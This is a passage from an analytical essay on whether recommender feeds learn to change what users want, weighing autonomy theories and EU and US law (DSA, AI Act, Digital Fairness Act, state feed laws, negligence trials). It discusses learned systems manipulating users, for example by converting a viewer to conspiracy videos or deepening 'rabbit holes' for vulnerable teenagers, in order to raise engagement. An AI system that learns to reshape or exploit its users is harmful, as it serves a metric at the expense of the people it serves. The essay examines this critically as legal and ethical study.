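That conclusion also requires that behaviour lean towards impulse. If behaviour were only a noisy guide to what people endorse, a feed would make mistakes in every direction, some in favour of their better intentions, and would not consistently pull them away from their aims. Brown cites some evidence of this lean from an experiment on digital addiction by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), which gave people a tool for setting limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to use it, 78% set binding limits and kept them through the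 last weeks of the study. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

People would have little reason to restrict themselves in this way if they endorsed all their viewing. But they kept 84% of it when they had a free way to cut back, so they may have been content with much of it. The experiment also covered phone use in general and did not isolate the effect of ranking.

Frankfurt's test compares the desires a person has at one time, so the argument misses the most worrying case in the theory of influence incentives, where a feed changes what its user wants. The converted Bob wants conspiracy videos and sees nothing wrong with wanting them. Because his desires agree, he passes the test. A feed that exploits a weakness its user regrets therefore fails the test, but it would pass if it also removed the regret.

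Some philosophers, including John Christman, therefore look at how a desire arose. In their view, a desire is not fully a person's own if she would reject it after learning how she got it. If Bob learned that a system had shown him those videos because converts watch more, he might be angry and start to doubt them. But he might not mind, and then the system would pass this historical test too, unless one adds that the conversion has damaged his judgement.

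### All media shape taste

An obvious reply is that people have always got their tastes from others. Brown stresses this point and therefore calls us "recommended selves". Friends suggest books, we choose where to stay from guidebooks, and a parent's awkward question can end a plan to become a doctor. No one has original preferences that a feed could leave untouched.

Users may also welcome the change. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The suggestions prompted her to consider the question, but she reached the conclusion herself. She might never have considered it if her feed had shown her only what she asked for, so Brown accepts that giving users more control can limit self-discovery.

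The same opacity can mislead users. Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with conservative religious content because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Unaware of the reason, she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her family. Brown proposes that recommenders explain in what respect they treat two users as alike.

The reply answers anyone who thinks shaping taste is wrong in itself, but it is a weaker defense of a system trained to keep people watching. A newspaper editor also influences readers and profits when they come back, but prints one front page for everyone and can't find out which version would bring back a particular reader. House's approval is good evidence because she examined the suggestion and was free to reject it. Approval is much weaker evidence when the process that produced it would have been rewarded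 equally for something the person had good reason to regret.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, is the closest EU law comes to regulating this process. Several of its articles apply to recommenders, and none of them requires proof that a company meant to change its users.

Article 27 requires online platforms to describe in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. A company could comply by explaining that it ranks videos by predicted viewing time. If the system had learned to turn users into viewers of serials, that tendency would not appear in the description, because no one chose it as a parameter.

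Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. A user who chooses this version avoids any manipulation that the recommender has learned to base on her history, even if no one has detected it. But she has to choose it, and switching may not undo earlier effects if she already follows accounts that the algorithm led her to, as has happened on X.

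The broadest duty, in Articles 34 and 35, requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and take reasonable measures against them. The assessment must consider how recommender systems contribute to these risks, which include "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on elections and civic discourse, and serious consequences for physical and mental well-being, among other things. The risk can come from a service's design or from how it functions, so the duty covers an incentive that a system learned by itself if the result is one of the listed harms. A shift in a user's interests from cooking to true crime is not a listed harm, but a steady change in political opinion might be, although someone would have to decide that it was negative.

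Finding such an effect depends on access to information held by the platform. Under Article 40, regulators can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules in force since October 2025. In principle, they could obtain records of past experiments, which an auditor would need to check whether a company had been selecting models that influence users. A platform can seek changes to a request by arguing that it would expose trade secrets or create security problems, and access to data does not let researchers retrain a ranker or run their own experiments. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

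Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act has limited relevance to rankings. It forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, for example with a misleading button, but it is doubtful whether the order of a feed counts as part of the interface. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that the article also excludes practices covered by EU consumer or data protection law.

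### The cases over addictive design

The Commission has begun to challenge the design of feeds under the duty to assess risk. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the Commission's preliminary finding of 6 February 2026 that TikTok had broken the DSA. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also thought TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

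Kuaishou's engineers took frequent return visits as a sign of satisfaction, whereas the Commission treats them as a possible symptom of compulsive use. A platform that rewards its system for return visits would therefore need further evidence, such as survey answers, to distinguish satisfaction from compulsion.

In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, and wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). On 6 November it made a second preliminary finding against TikTok, which directly concerns ranking. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect": the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, which can harm vulnerable adults and minors.

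A myopic recommender could create such a rabbit hole just by correctly predicting that a lonely teenager will watch sad videos to the end. The DSA makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users", according to Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Commission therefore does not have to show that the system gains from changing the teenager. This makes enforcement easier, but it also means that even a final decision against TikTok would not establish that its system had learned to manipulate anyone.

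All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum would be about €1.8 billion on Negreiro and Anaç's estimate of TikTok's turnover, or about $11 billion if the calculation uses the revenue that its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for in 2025.

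Critics doubt the theory behind the cases. Mbioh (2025) argues in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act* that the law treats compulsive use as a response to stimuli such as autoplay and plays down its personal and social causes. The ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might cover books and television. The first objection has limited force against the DSA, because a risk assessment does not need a diagnosis. The second is more serious, because people also stay up late reading novels. Evidence that users try to restrict their own use, as in the experiment with phone limits, would distinguish compulsive use better than time spent does.

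For children, guidelines under the DSA come close to adopting Brown's argument. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they advise platforms to prioritise what children explicitly say over signals from their behaviour. The DSA has no equivalent for adults.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A recommender trained on data counts as an AI system under the Act. To fall under the main ban, a system must meet four conditions:

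- It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques covers those with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, which suggests that intent is unnecessary. Under one of the Act's recitals, a provider need not have intended the harm. But the ban also uses the word "purposefully", which suggests that some intent is required, and it is unclear whose purpose counts when an algorithm has found the technique by trial and error. In its 2025 guidelines on the ban, the Commission recognises that a system may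 learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone having planned it. Courts could still read "purposefully" more narrowly.

The other conditions would exclude most feeds anyway. The viewer who can't stop watching her true-crime series has lost some evenings, which is hardly significant harm. The harm to Bob could be serious, but a regulator would have to identify a decision he would not have taken without the system, and nobody can observe what he would have done without it. Small shifts across a large population are the least likely to meet the conditions. The shift in opinion that X's algorithm caused may have mattered politically without causing any one user significant harm. A separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation does not require a purposeful technique, but it keeps the harm threshold.

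### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that would go further. In its explanatory part, the Commission notes that the existing 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices predates the attention economy. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the act and another recent proposal, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither proposal is law yet. The Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

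Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It would close the gap left by the DSA's exclusions, and a regulator would have to prove only that deception or manipulation was likely, not that the trader intended it. Another clarification may matter more for feeds. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft counts continuing to use a service among the "transactional decisions" that consumer law protects. A practice that unfairly keeps someone scrolling could then be unlawful even if she spends no money.

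*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that services would also have to let adults switch off features "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use. This wording deals more directly than the other European texts with an incentive that nobody intended. A company could not defend itself by saying that the algorithm had found the strategy on its own if a careful company would have foreseen that it might. Published work on influence incentives makes that defence harder each year, at least for systems that reward return visits over several weeks.

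But the switch would apply to features, and press accounts of the draft give autoplay, streaks and notifications unrelated to the user's own activity as examples. Someone who turned them all off could still have a feed ranked to encourage habitual use. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. The Commission's own case against TikTok supports this criticism. Negreiro and Anaç report that optional controls might not be enough in that case, and that the company might have to change the core of its design.

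### American feed laws and trials

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA, and state laws on feeds mostly protect minors. In 2024, California and New York passed laws against showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Neither law requires evidence of addiction. Both broadly define an addictive feed as one that selects or orders other users' posts according to information about the user or her device. Exceptions include posts from accounts she has chosen to follow and results she has searched for.

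A definition based on inputs avoids the problem of intent. If a system can't use a child's viewing history, any incentive it has learned from that history disappears. The law also removes useful matching, and it counts a harmless feed of chess videos as addictive if the feed is personalised. Once a parent consents, the law places no limit on what the system optimises, and it gives adults no protection.

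New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Draft rules came out in September 2025. That same month, a federal appeals court upheld most of California's law against a challenge from NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, but blocked a provision on displaying like counts. As passed, the California law also requires platforms to check users' ages from January 2027.

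The main legal objection to such laws is that ranking posts is a form of speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as expression, comparable to an editor's. But it expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Regulators may find laws on those feeds easier to defend, because it is harder to argue that a law suppresses a company's message if nobody at the company chose it. Real feeds combine learned predictions with deliberate rules, so courts will have to decide which combinations count as speech.

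In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Negreiro and Anaç describe this as the first time a US jury had held major social media companies liable on that ground. TikTok had settled before the trial. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), the plaintiff, known as K.G.M., had used social media for up to 16 hours a day as a teenager. The same report states that California, Colorado and two other states are seeking $1.4 trillion from Meta over similar allegations.

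Negligence does not require intent. A plaintiff has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm and that the failure injured her. A learned incentive to manipulate users could meet this standard, especially if the company's own tests had shown signs of it. Proving the injury is harder, because courts do not award damages for a changed preference in itself, and a plaintiff with depression must show that the design contributed to it even though many other things in her life could have caused it. In the Los Angeles trial, according to the Chinese report, K.G.M.'s lawyers produced an internal Meta document from 2015 about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to retain them. When an algorithm has found such a weakness without anyone having designed it to, there may be no such document, and the case would rest on the company's logs, test results and launch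 decisions.
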